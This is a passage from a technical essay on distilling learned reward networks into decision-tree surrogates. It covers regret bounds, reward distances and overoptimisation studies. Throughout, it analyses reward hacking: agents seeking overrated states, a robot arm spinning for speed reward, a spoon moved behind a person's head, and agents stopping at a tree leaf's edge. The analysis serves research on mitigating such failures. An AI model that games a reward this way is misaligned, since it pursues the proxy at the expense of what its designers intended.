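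In offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a fixed dataset, this ratio is called the concentrability coefficient. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it for the best policy only, and notes that it approaches 1 when the data resemble an expert's behaviour. Older analyses bounded it for every policy at once, which requires data that cover all states and actions (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Without any bound on the ratio, a general guarantee is unlikely. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that sample-efficient learning is then impossible even with otherwise benign data, though it deals with learning value estimates, not rewards.

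Covering the best policy isn't enough for a surrogate. The regret splits exactly into three parts:

$$J(\pi_N,R_N)-J(\pi_S,R_N) = \sum\mu_{\pi_N}(R_N-R_S) \;+\; \big[J(\pi_N,R_S)-J(\pi_S,R_S)\big] \;+\; \sum\mu_{\pi_S}(R_S-R_N)$$

The bracket is never positive, since $\pi_S$ is the best policy under the surrogate. So policy loss can come only from underestimates where the network's best policy goes and overestimates where the surrogate's best policy goes. Distillation data from a well-trained agent help reduce the underestimates but not the overestimates, because nobody knows where $\pi_S$ goes until it has been trained.

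Trees minimise squared error, and a squared version of the bound fits them better. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi\,|R_S-R_N| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,d)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum d\,(R_S-R_N)^2}$$

where $\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|d) = \sum (\mu_\pi-d)^2/d$ measures how far the policy's occupancy is from the data. For the policy that stays in the 1% state, the first square root is 10, so the bound multiplies the root-mean-square error by 10 instead of multiplying the average error by 100.

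### Two trees with almost the same fidelity error

Two invented examples share the same gold reward and the same mix of distillation data. In each, an agent can settle in one of three states. States A and B are five steps from the start and C is one step away, and the steps on the way earn no reward. A makes up 49% of the data, B 50% and C 1%. The surrogate tree has two leaves, so it makes one cut along one feature. The states are ordered A, B, C along that feature in the first example and B, A, C in the second. CART picks the cut with the smaller squared error, which puts C in a leaf with B in the first example and with A in the second.

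| State | Share of data | Gold reward | Network that overrates C | Its tree | Network that rates C about right | Its tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.884 |
| B | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.514 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 1.2 | 0.514 | 0.1 | 0.884 |

An agent trained on the network that overrates C settles in C and earns no gold reward. The tree averages C's reward of 1.2 into a leaf that consists almost entirely of B, which lowers it to 0.514. An agent trained on the tree correctly settles in A.

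An agent trained on the other network settles in A. The tree for that network puts C in the same leaf as A and, because of A's data, gives both states a reward of 0.884. An agent trained on the tree therefore prefers the state it can reach sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, C is worth $0.884 \times 0.99 = 0.875$ and A is worth $0.884 \times 0.99^5 = 0.841$, so the agent settles in C and earns nothing.

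The trees' fidelity errors, 0.014 and 0.016, don't show that one tree rescues the agent and the other ruins it. Scoring the new agents with the reward networks doesn't reliably show this either, because both scores fall. Ignoring travel time, the rescued agent gets 0.9 per step from its network, compared with 1.2 for an agent trained on that network, and the ruined agent gets 0.1 compared with 0.9. The only hint is that the ruined agent's score drops more, and that hint would disappear if the network had overrated C by more.

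The three-part formula accounts for the ruined agent's loss exactly. The tree underestimates A by 0.016 and overestimates C by 0.784, which adds up to the 0.8 that the agent loses per step under the network. The general bounds are looser, allowing a loss of up to 1.6 in the version based on the average gap and up to 0.9 in the squared version.

### Low error, high regret

Errors in a learned reward can cause policy loss even when there is plenty of data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the gold reward is a weighted sum of known features and fits the weights to $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood, under the Bradley–Terry model. Measured on the data's mix of comparisons, the error in the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Yet there are problems in which the policy that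 always takes the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for every $n$ above 1.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the subject, attributes reward hacking to optimisation concentrating where the reward error is large and positive. This effect corresponds to the overestimate term in the three-part formula.

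Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, or lowering the reward assigned to actions that the data represent poorly. The resulting policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as long as the data cover the best policy well enough. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) finds a similar contrast. Its bound for a policy that takes the highest estimated reward depends on the largest error over all the candidate actions, while its pessimistic policy subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the data. The paper notes that its bounds give no guarantee if the coverage coefficient is infinite.

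One way to add pessimism to a tree is to subtract a penalty from each leaf, with larger penalties for leaves that have fewer samples. This would heavily penalize a leaf like the one in Bewley and colleagues' Chase tree that contained a single step. But it would barely penalize state C in the example above, because C's leaf contains half of all the data. To penalize C properly, the penalty would have to depend on how common each individual state is, and a person reading the tree would then have to understand the penalty function too.

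The other way to limit the damage is to keep the policy near the data, which limits the ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the $\chi^2$ divergence between the occupancies of the new policy and the base policy, and prove that the penalised return is a lower bound on the improvement in gold return. The better the training reward correlates with the gold reward on the base policy's behaviour, the smaller the penalty can be. Language-model training usually penalises changes in the distribution of actions instead. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising changes in occupancy because occupancy also reflects the states that the actions lead to, and this gave more gold reward in every environment they tried.

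For a surrogate, the distillation data would be the natural choice of base behaviour. But the penalty applies to good departures from that behaviour as well as bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four small gridworlds with ten training runs each. It looks for a penalty weight that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that hacks the observed reward. In many cases no such weight exists, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also rules out the improvement.

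### When the tree's error cancels the network's

The surrogate's error relative to the gold reward is the learned network's error plus the error from copying that network. A bound adds the sizes of the two errors, so distillation can only loosen it. But the errors sometimes have opposite signs and offset each other, as when the tree lowered the reward of the overrated state C towards B's.

For a tree whose leaves hold the average network reward, there is an exact condition for this. Averaging over the distillation data,

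$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_S-R_G)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R_N-R_G)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(R_S-R_N)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{leaf}}(R_N,R_G)\big]$$

The last term is the covariance, within each leaf, between the network's rewards and the gold rewards. Each leaf discards all the variation in the network's reward inside it. If that variation was unrelated to the gold reward, the covariance is zero and the tree is closer to the gold reward than the network is, by exactly the squared fidelity error, so a less faithful copy is a better reward. If the variation followed the gold reward closely, the covariance term outweighs this gain and the tree is further from the gold reward than the network is.

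Averaging the network's reward within a leaf reduces the error against the gold reward if the gold reward rises by less than 0.5 for each rise of 1 in the network's reward, and increases the error if this slope is above 0.5. The network that overrates C gives C a reward 0.7 higher than B, but C's gold reward is 0.5 lower. The slope is negative, and averaging reduces the mean squared error from 0.019 to 0.008. The other network gives A a reward 0.8 higher than C, and A's gold reward is 1 higher. The slope is 1.25, and averaging increases the error from 0.005 to 0.014. Checking the slope in practice requires some gold labels, or new human judgements, for pairs of states in the same leaf.

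*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a more general version for a strong student model trained on a weaker teacher's labels under squared error. If the student's class of functions is convex (it includes every weighted average of any two of its functions) and contains the true function, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit between student and teacher.

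Rewards that are constant on a *fixed* set of leaves form a convex class, but trees that choose their own cuts don't. For example, averaging a two-leaf tree that cuts at 3 degrees with one that cuts at 5 degrees gives a reward with three levels, which no two-leaf tree can represent. The other condition, that the class contains the true reward, is also harder to meet here than in the original setting. The 2024 paper has an error term for when this condition fails. That term goes to zero as the student becomes more expressive, but people deliberately make surrogates less expressive than their teachers. The theorem is most relevant to tasks whose gold reward has a few flat levels, such as a fixed penalty for flying too low.

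Later work relaxes the convexity condition. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to other loss functions and, for non-convex classes, study combinations of $k$ student models, with an extra error that vanishes as $k$ grows. Averaging dozens of trees would bring a reward surrogate closer to that guarantee but make it much harder to read. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) does not require convexity. Its student gains the most when its predictions match the average over the teachers that could have produced it, rather than the one teacher it was trained on. That suggests training several reward networks and distilling their average into the tree, since averaging would cancel some of their individual quirks before distillation.

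All of these results concern average error on the data, so the occupancy ratio problem applies to them too. A tree can be closer to the gold reward than the network is on 99% of the data and still give a high reward to one bad state that the agent learns to seek out.

### What holds for any pair of rewards

Under the strict definition from Skalse and colleagues, a pair of reward functions is hackable if they ever rank two policies in opposite orders. Over all stochastic policies, nearly every pair is hackable. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies. Return is linear in occupancy, so the policies with equal return under one reward lie on a flat surface. Unless the surfaces of two rewards are parallel, they cross, and the wedge between them contains policies that have a higher return than those at the crossing under one reward and a lower return under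 the other.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the training reward, or nearly deterministic, doesn't rule out hacking, because those sets still have volume and the surfaces of equal return still cross inside them. For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, there is always some reward that differs non-trivially from the gold reward without being hackable, but the room for simplification can be small. A toy environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. For each policy ordering that a reward can produce, a simplified reward can make exactly two of the four equal in value, and any attempt to merge three makes all four equal. A tree with few leaves merges far more than that, and CART has no mechanism for limiting it to harmless merges.

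The definition also counts reversals too small to matter, so Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose gold returns are within some $\varepsilon$ of each other. Another way to loosen the definition is to compare policies only with a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and proves that the best policy for its repaired reward earns at least as much gold return as the reference policy. This guarantee is achievable, but it is weak if the reference policy earns little gold return.

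Regret bounds give a number instead of a yes or no. A useful bound has to ignore reward differences that don't affect behaviour, such as scale and potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance that ignores these differences, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It cancels any potential shaping by adding to each reward a correction made of average rewards over random states and actions. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

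The regret under a reward $R$ from using the other reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\|R\|_2$ is the root-mean-square size of $R$ and $K$ is again the occupancy ratio. The constant is large. Suppose every reward is either $+1$ or $-1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that the worst possible loss is 200. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.98 has a distance of 0.1, and even with perfect coverage ($K = 1$) the bound allows a loss of 160. It is more useful as a reason to trust the ranking of several surrogates than as a certificate for one of them.

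EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from surrogate to gold is at most the distance from surrogate to network plus the distance from network to gold. Measuring the distance from surrogate to network requires no human labels.

To test the weak point, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage with a reward learned from preferences, measuring each one's distance from the true reward on transitions from different policies.

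| Transitions from | Distance of Mirage from true reward | Distance of preference-learned reward from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| Expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.057 |

On random or expert data alone, Mirage looked better than the preference-learned reward, but agents trained on it got a return of −30.4, against −5.57 for the preference-learned reward and −5.19 for the true one. The problem showed up only on a mixture of the two kinds of data, because the expert's moves took the agent round the wall and the random moves took it away from the goal. A surrogate that overestimates one rare state has the same kind of flaw as Mirage, so its distance from the network should also be measured on broader data than any one policy produces.

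Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward rather than with the range of returns that policies can achieve. A heavily shaped reward can be large at every step even though all policies earn nearly the same, and the bound is then useless. Their STARC metrics use the environment's dynamics to remove two harmless kinds of variation, which are shaping and spreading a reward differently over the possible next states without changing its average. They prove an upper bound on the regret, relative to the full range of returns, of moving between any two policies when the move does not lower the return under the training reward. They also prove a matching lower bound, which means that if the distance is large, some pair of policies has a large regret. Any other distance with both properties can differ from theirs only by constant factors.

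On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778 and that of the corresponding STARC distance was 0.856. Estimates from samples are noisier. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, though the correct value is 0. A reward with a second, false target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negated reward 1.71, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly even though the values were wrong. Such estimates would be enough to discard the worst of several candidate surrogates before training an agent on each.

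### Agents that don't reach the optimum

Most of the regret bounds above, though not the STARC bound, assume that training finds the best policy for the surrogate. Real training often doesn't, which can hide a flaw in the surrogate. For example, an agent that never discovers state C can't be ruined by it. Imperfect training can also make a harmless surrogate look bad.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the current average. The familiar error is giving a bad output the highest reward. A subtler error occurs when a bad output starts out more likely than the best one and its training reward is above the policy's current average but below the best output's reward. The policy can then stall near the bad output for a long time. The best output still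 has the highest reward, so there is no hacking, and the policy that is optimal under the training reward has zero regret.

A tree gives a bad state a middling reward whenever it averages that state into a leaf with decent ones. In the example where the tree helps the agent, C's reward falls from 1.2 to 0.514, but its gold reward is 0 and it is only one step from the start. A newly initialised agent will find C long before A, and 0.514 is probably more than it is receiving at that point. With enough exploration, it moves on to A. In a short training run, it might stay in C, and someone comparing gold returns would blame the tree for a failure that more training would have fixed.

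## When a simpler reward reduces hacking

Distillation may discard more of a reward network's errors than of what it learned correctly, for two reasons. A decision tree averages the reward within each leaf, which flattens isolated spikes, and a small model has little capacity for features that only correlated with success in the data. Nobody seems to have tested either argument on a distilled reward. The relevant experiments compare larger and smaller neural networks, and the numerical examples of trees here are invented.

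### Averaging away isolated errors

Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much an agent gains when its training reward is noisy. Suppose the training reward $\hat X$ is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed. Among states with a training reward of $\hat x$, the average gold reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

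If the two variances are equal, an agent that finds states with a training reward 2 points above average gains only 1 point of gold reward, and the other point is noise.

Averaging many states in a leaf reduces noise, but it also removes the differences in gold reward between those states. The table compares a network with trees distilled from it. The gold reward and the network's noise both have a variance of 1, and each leaf averages 100 states. The last column shows how much gold reward comes with each standard deviation of training reward.

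| Reward | Share of gold variance that lies between leaves | Noise within a leaf | Mean squared error against gold | Gold reward per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | – | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Tree | 60% | independent | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Tree | 30% | independent | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Tree | 60% | correlation of 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The tree is better for the agent only when its leaves capture most of the gold reward's variation and the noise is independent from state to state. Assuming independence is optimistic, because networks are fairly smooth and each leaf groups similar states, whose errors are probably similar too. The 30% tree also shows that a lower error doesn't guarantee a better training reward. Part of the network's error comes from the scale of its rewards, so halving them all would cut the error to 0.50 without changing which policy is best.

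Even in the favourable case, a simpler reward helps less than it seems to if the agent optimises hard. Gao and colleagues point out that when the noise is normally distributed, more training reward always means more gold reward on average. An agent trained on a small tree also runs out of better leaves to reach long before an agent trained on a network runs out of better states.

The case for a simpler reward is much stronger when the network's errors are spikes. Suppose the network is exactly right except in one state out of 1,000, scattered at random, where it adds 10 to the reward. The variance of this error is only 0.1, so by the formula 91% of any gain in training reward would be real. But the error is far from normally distributed. Almost every state with a network reward near 10 is a spike, and its gold reward is on average no better than that of any other state. An agent that optimises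 hard would seek out the spikes and gain no gold reward. In a tree with large leaves, the spikes raise each leaf's reward by only about 0.01, which is too little to attract the agent.

This works only when the spikes are scattered. If the network assigns too much reward across a whole region that a single threshold can separate, splitting at that threshold may reduce the squared error enough for the tree to give the region its own leaf, which keeps the inflated reward.

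### Dropping features that only accompany success

Bewley and colleagues prefer small trees partly because of *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), which studied reward networks that predict preferences well but still produce bad agents. To get trajectories of varying quality, Tien, He and colleagues mixed different amounts of random action into an expert policy. They labelled pairs of trajectories using each task's own reward and fitted a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, to up to 52,326 comparisons. They then trained agents on the network for a million steps and compared them with agents trained on the task's own reward.

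| Task | Network's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate of agents trained on the network | Success rate of agents trained on the gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move a robot arm to a target) | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding (bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching (scratch a spot on a person's arm) | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, agents trained on the network received more total reward from it than agents trained on the gold reward did. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, not from poor training.

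The arm in Reacher folded up and spun. In the training data, fast movement occurred slightly more often with high reward, so the network gave a little reward for speed, and the spinning arm moved far faster than anything in the data. Retraining the network without features that the gold reward doesn't use, such as joint angles and speeds, drastically improved the agents.

Distillation could have a similar effect here. Suppose the network adds 0.01 to the reward per unit of speed, and speeds in the distillation data have a standard deviation of 5. Speed then contributes only 0.0025 to the variance of the network's reward, so a small tree would probably never split on it. An arm spinning at 200 units would get 2 per step from the network for its speed and nothing from the tree. This is the best case for distillation, because the wrong feature has little effect on the network's reward in the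 distillation data and a large effect only after the agent is trained.

In Feeding, the network used a relevant feature, the distance between spoon and mouth, in the wrong way. Nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from in front, so the network rewarded a smaller *signed* distance instead of a smaller absolute distance, and the robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing irrelevant features didn't fix this, and a small tree wouldn't either, since the distance to the mouth is one of the first things it would test. Itch Scratching failed because scratching depends on a combination of force, contact and movement since the previous step, which the networks didn't learn from the raw measurements, even with more data and more capacity. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues supplied a feature recording whether the robot had scratched.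 A small tree has even less capacity to represent that combination.

They also varied the size of the network directly and measured the EPIC distance from the gold reward, both on the states used for reward learning and on the states that agents visited during training.

| Hidden layers | Distance on reward-learning states | Distance on states visited in training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
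| Three of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network was a better copy than the smaller one where it had data but a worse one where the agents went, as the argument for simplicity implies. The effect on the agents' performance was less clear. On the smallest dataset, of 780 comparisons, larger networks gave worse policies. With 52,326 comparisons, performance on Feeding improved steadily with network size, while on Reacher it improved at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. These results support the claim that extra capacity can hurt, particularly when labels are scarce, but not that shrinking the model always helps. Even the smaller network has roughly 10,000 weights, while a tree with 20 leaves has 19 cuts and 20 rewards, so the trend would have to continue to much smaller models to apply to such trees.

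Some evidence from language models points the other way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries. They then measured how well a summary's length alone predicted how much training had raised or lowered its probability. Length was the best predictor for the smallest model, which also began to overoptimize soonest. They hypothesise that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. Their methods train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so the small model was both the policy and the implicit reward. Still, the finding suggests that the feature-dropping argument holds only when the misleading feature is weak or complicated. A small model may depend more on a feature that is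 simple and predicts well on the data, as length did.

Two methods that simplify reward models for language models also differ from distillation, because they simplify while the model learns from preferences. The preference labels therefore influence what the model keeps, whereas in distillation only the network's outputs do. *InfoRM* (2024) compresses the reward model's internal representation, keeping what helps to predict preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the representation sparse to suppress misleading features.

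### What a copy can't know

A surrogate learns about the gold reward only through the network, so it inherits all of the network's broad errors. Distillation can't determine whether a spoon behind the head is good or bad if the labels left that unclear.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* offers a way to make this precise. It models a set of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers some of the answers, and a share $p$ of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. However one turns the comparisons into a policy, its average gain in gold reward over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most

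$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

With $p = 0.01$, the limit is about $3.3\sigma$ for 10,000 comparisons and $3.9\sigma$ for 100,000. Distilling the network adds no comparisons, so it can't raise this limit and can at best bring the policy closer to it.

But the model leaves out the one thing distillation adds, the assumption that the gold reward is simple. When every answer's reward is independent of every other's, a simple model has no pattern to find. In control tasks, if the gold reward really is a few penalties and bonuses with sharp limits, then assuming so is informative, and a tree can correct a network's errors without new labels. If the gold reward instead depends on a smooth combination of many features, the assumption is false and adds errors. The regularization argument therefore needs a condition on the task as well as one on the network's errors.

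### Losing the rare penalties

A tree can miss a genuine penalty for the same reason it removes a spurious spike, as with the rare low altitudes in the Chase task. How early the tree makes a split for a penalty depends on what else the reward contains. Suppose the network has correctly learned a reward of −10 for an accident that occurs in 0.1% of transitions. This penalty adds about $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$ to the variance of the reward, while an ordinary term with a standard deviation of 0.5, such as a small reward for moving at the right speed, adds 0.25.

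If the ordinary term is spread evenly over its range, one cut through the middle removes three quarters of its variance, or 0.19. A cut that isolates the accidents removes 0.1, so the first cut splits the ordinary term. This does little harm when there is only one such term, because cutting it again would remove at most 0.05, and so the next cuts isolate the penalty.

With several ordinary terms of the same size, the tree cuts on the accident penalty only after it has cut on each of those terms once in every branch. If the terms are independent, that takes 8 leaves with three terms and 32 with five, so with five terms a tree limited to 20 leaves would have no cut for the accident. Each leaf's reward would be 0.01 lower to account for the accident, and the average absolute error from leaving out the cut would be only 0.02. But an agent trained on this tree could gain 0.1 from an action that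 is certain to cause the accident, while losing almost 10 under the learned reward each time.

Skalse and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a simplified reward can safely leave out details if, roughly, those details together matter less than any detail that remains. In their cleaning-robot example, if all three rooms are worth 1, rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe. Rewarding only the attic is not, because the robot would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms. Squared error doesn't follow this rule, and can rank a large penalty as the least important detail because it is rare.

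Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied rewards that leave out some of the features people care about. They showed that optimising such a reward can drive the true reward arbitrarily low when each feature has diminishing returns and improving one feature requires giving up increasing amounts of the others. Neglecting the omitted features is enough to cause this harm if it frees up resources for the rewarded ones.

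*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar mechanism, which it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Optimisation pushes a policy into the proxy's null space, the differences in behaviour that don't change the proxy's score. In a hard tree, the null space includes every difference between states in the same leaf, and it grows as the tree shrinks. Losing the network's distinctions within a leaf is harmless when they were noise, but when one of them was a penalty, even a tiny advantage elsewhere is enough to lead the agent into the penalised states.

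### Optimising a smaller copy

Gao and colleagues ran the closest controlled study of optimising a copy of a reward. Their gold model can be treated as the reward network, and the proxies trained on its comparisons as the surrogates. The study used language models, and even its smallest proxy, with 3 million parameters, is far larger than a readable tree.

They trained the proxies on 90,000 comparisons and kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. They optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its distribution of answers and the starting policy's. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score followed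 these curves:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients are fitted separately for each method, but in both, $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ governs how fast further optimisation reduces them. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. The gold score then peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $4.5$ and raises it from 1.4 to 1.8. Larger proxies could therefore be optimised further before the gold score fell, and they reached higher gold scores, which is evidence against using simpler proxies.

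Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to failures on answers unlike those in the training data, and its drop in larger models to their greater robustness on such answers. If so, a small proxy's problem is poor generalisation, which averaging over a leaf does not fix. They also found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If that holds for trees, a tree's size matters only through how well it predicts gold preferences. The curves can't show whether a copy can improve on a flawed teacher, because the teacher here was right by definition.

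Rafailov and colleagues later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted methods with no separate reward model. In place of the gold score, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than a human-written one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) extended the curves to include the amount of preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, $M$, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. This law held at each proxy size, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments tested the shape of the curve, not whether larger proxies did better.

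Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested the effect of judge size in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories, using the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, larger judges that answered directly produced better policies, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. Size had a less regular effect for judges that wrote out their reasoning first.

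Their other findings suggest that choosing a surrogate by its fidelity is risky. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set more often than the direct-answer judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained on direct-answer judges reached higher gold ratings. In the 4-billion case, the peak was 961 Elo points with the direct judge and 803 with the reasoning judge, whose policy later fell to 501. Reasoning judges from partway through training also sometimes made better training rewards than the finished, more accurate ones. Stopping training early is a common form of regularization, so this is the closest these studies come to showing that a less exact copy can be the better reward. But the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and the gold judge is itself a learned model, which agreed with the votes of Reddit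 users 79% of the time. Raychev and colleagues tried a different learned judge in a limited follow-up, and the overall result was inconclusive.

New gold labels help more reliably than changing the model size. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds, each with a reward model retrained on fresh labels, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation shrank, especially when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds, but most methods gained little after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. A surrogate refitted to a frozen network gets no new gold labels.

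### Which of the network's errors reach the tree

Distillation helps if the network's errors are scattered, or if they depend on features that barely affect its reward on the distillation data. It doesn't help with errors that are broad or that involve a feature the tree needs. Rare penalties must also be few enough, or large enough, for the tree to give them their own splits. Whoever collects the distillation data has some control over this, because that data determines whether an error is rare or common.

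Episodes from the agent that trained alongside the network contain few penalties and many of the network errors that the agent learned to exploit. In Reacher, for example, if half the recorded steps came from an arm spinning at 200 units and half from a slow one, the same invented reward of 0.01 per unit of speed would contribute a variance of about 1, compared with 0.0025 in the ordinary data. The tree would then probably test speed first and reward the arm for spinning. Whether a tree distilled from the network keeps the exploit can therefore depend on which episodes it is fitted to.

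Trajectories that range from expert to random behaviour, like those Tien and colleagues used for reward learning, avoid much of this problem because none of them came from a policy optimised for the network's reward.

Training a second network on the same comparisons from a different random start gives a rough idea of whether errors are scattered, without any new labels. If the two networks give different rewards to individual states within a leaf but similar averages for the whole leaf, averaging is probably removing noise. If both give a state a reward that stands out from the rest of its leaf, the difference may be a real penalty and is worth checking before the tree averages it away. Agreement doesn't show that the networks are right, though. Two networks trained on the Feeding comparisons would probably both reward a spoon behind the head, because hardly any of the trajectories went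 there. Finding that error requires a new human judgement about a spoon in the wrong place.

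## Exploits at the thresholds of a tree reward

A tree can add errors even where the network is right and the distillation data are plentiful. Every state in a leaf gets the same reward, so the leaf's worst state gets more than the network would give it and its best state gets less. An agent trained on the tree gains nothing by moving to the leaf's best state, but it does gain by entering the leaf early, because it earns the leaf's reward at every step inside and later rewards count for less. It therefore tends to stop at the point in the leaf that is easiest to reach, which is usually on the edge, where the overestimate is often largest.

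### Stopping at the edge of a leaf

Suppose a robot should drive to a charging station, and the reward network gives it $1 - x/10$ per step at a distance of $x$ metres. The tree's best leaf covers all distances below 2 metres. If the distillation data cover those distances evenly, the leaf gives a reward of 0.9 throughout. A robot trained on the tree can therefore stop just inside 2 metres. The network gives about 0.8 there and 1.0 at the station, so the robot loses about 0.2 per step under the network. About 0.1 of this loss comes from the leaf overestimating the reward at its edge, and 0.1 from underestimating it at the station.

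Fidelity error can fall while this loss stays the same. Suppose the data instead come from a well-trained robot that spends 95% of its time at the station and the rest spread evenly over the last 2 metres. The leaf's reward rises to 0.995, and the average gap between tree and network falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A robot trained on the new tree still stops at 2 metres and loses 0.2 per step.

In this example, only the width of the best leaf affects where the robot ends up, and halving that width halves the loss. But CART chooses splits by how much they reduce squared error, and when the data are concentrated around the station, splitting the best leaf reduces it very little.

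Every position inside the leaf earns the same reward, so where the robot settles depends on other factors. A small penalty for movement makes it stop as soon as it enters. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for varied actions, which gives the robot a slight reason to go further in, because random movements near the edge might carry it out of the leaf. Potential shaping that rewards getting closer to the station wouldn't make any position in the leaf better than another, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

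If docking ended the episode, the robot would even earn more reward by never docking, as happens with any reward that is always positive. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate this way.

The exact position of an edge depends partly on which samples happen to be in the data. Any cut between two neighbouring samples gives the same squared error, so the algorithm needs a convention for choosing one. Bewley and Lecue considered every value that occurs in the labelled trajectories. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), a later paper on reward trees, gives the midpoints between neighbouring values as an example. If the last good sample lies at 2 metres and the first bad one at 6, a midpoint cut at 4 metres extends the good leaf 2 metres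 beyond its last sample, and an approaching agent reaches that unsampled part first.

### Trees learned from 600 labels

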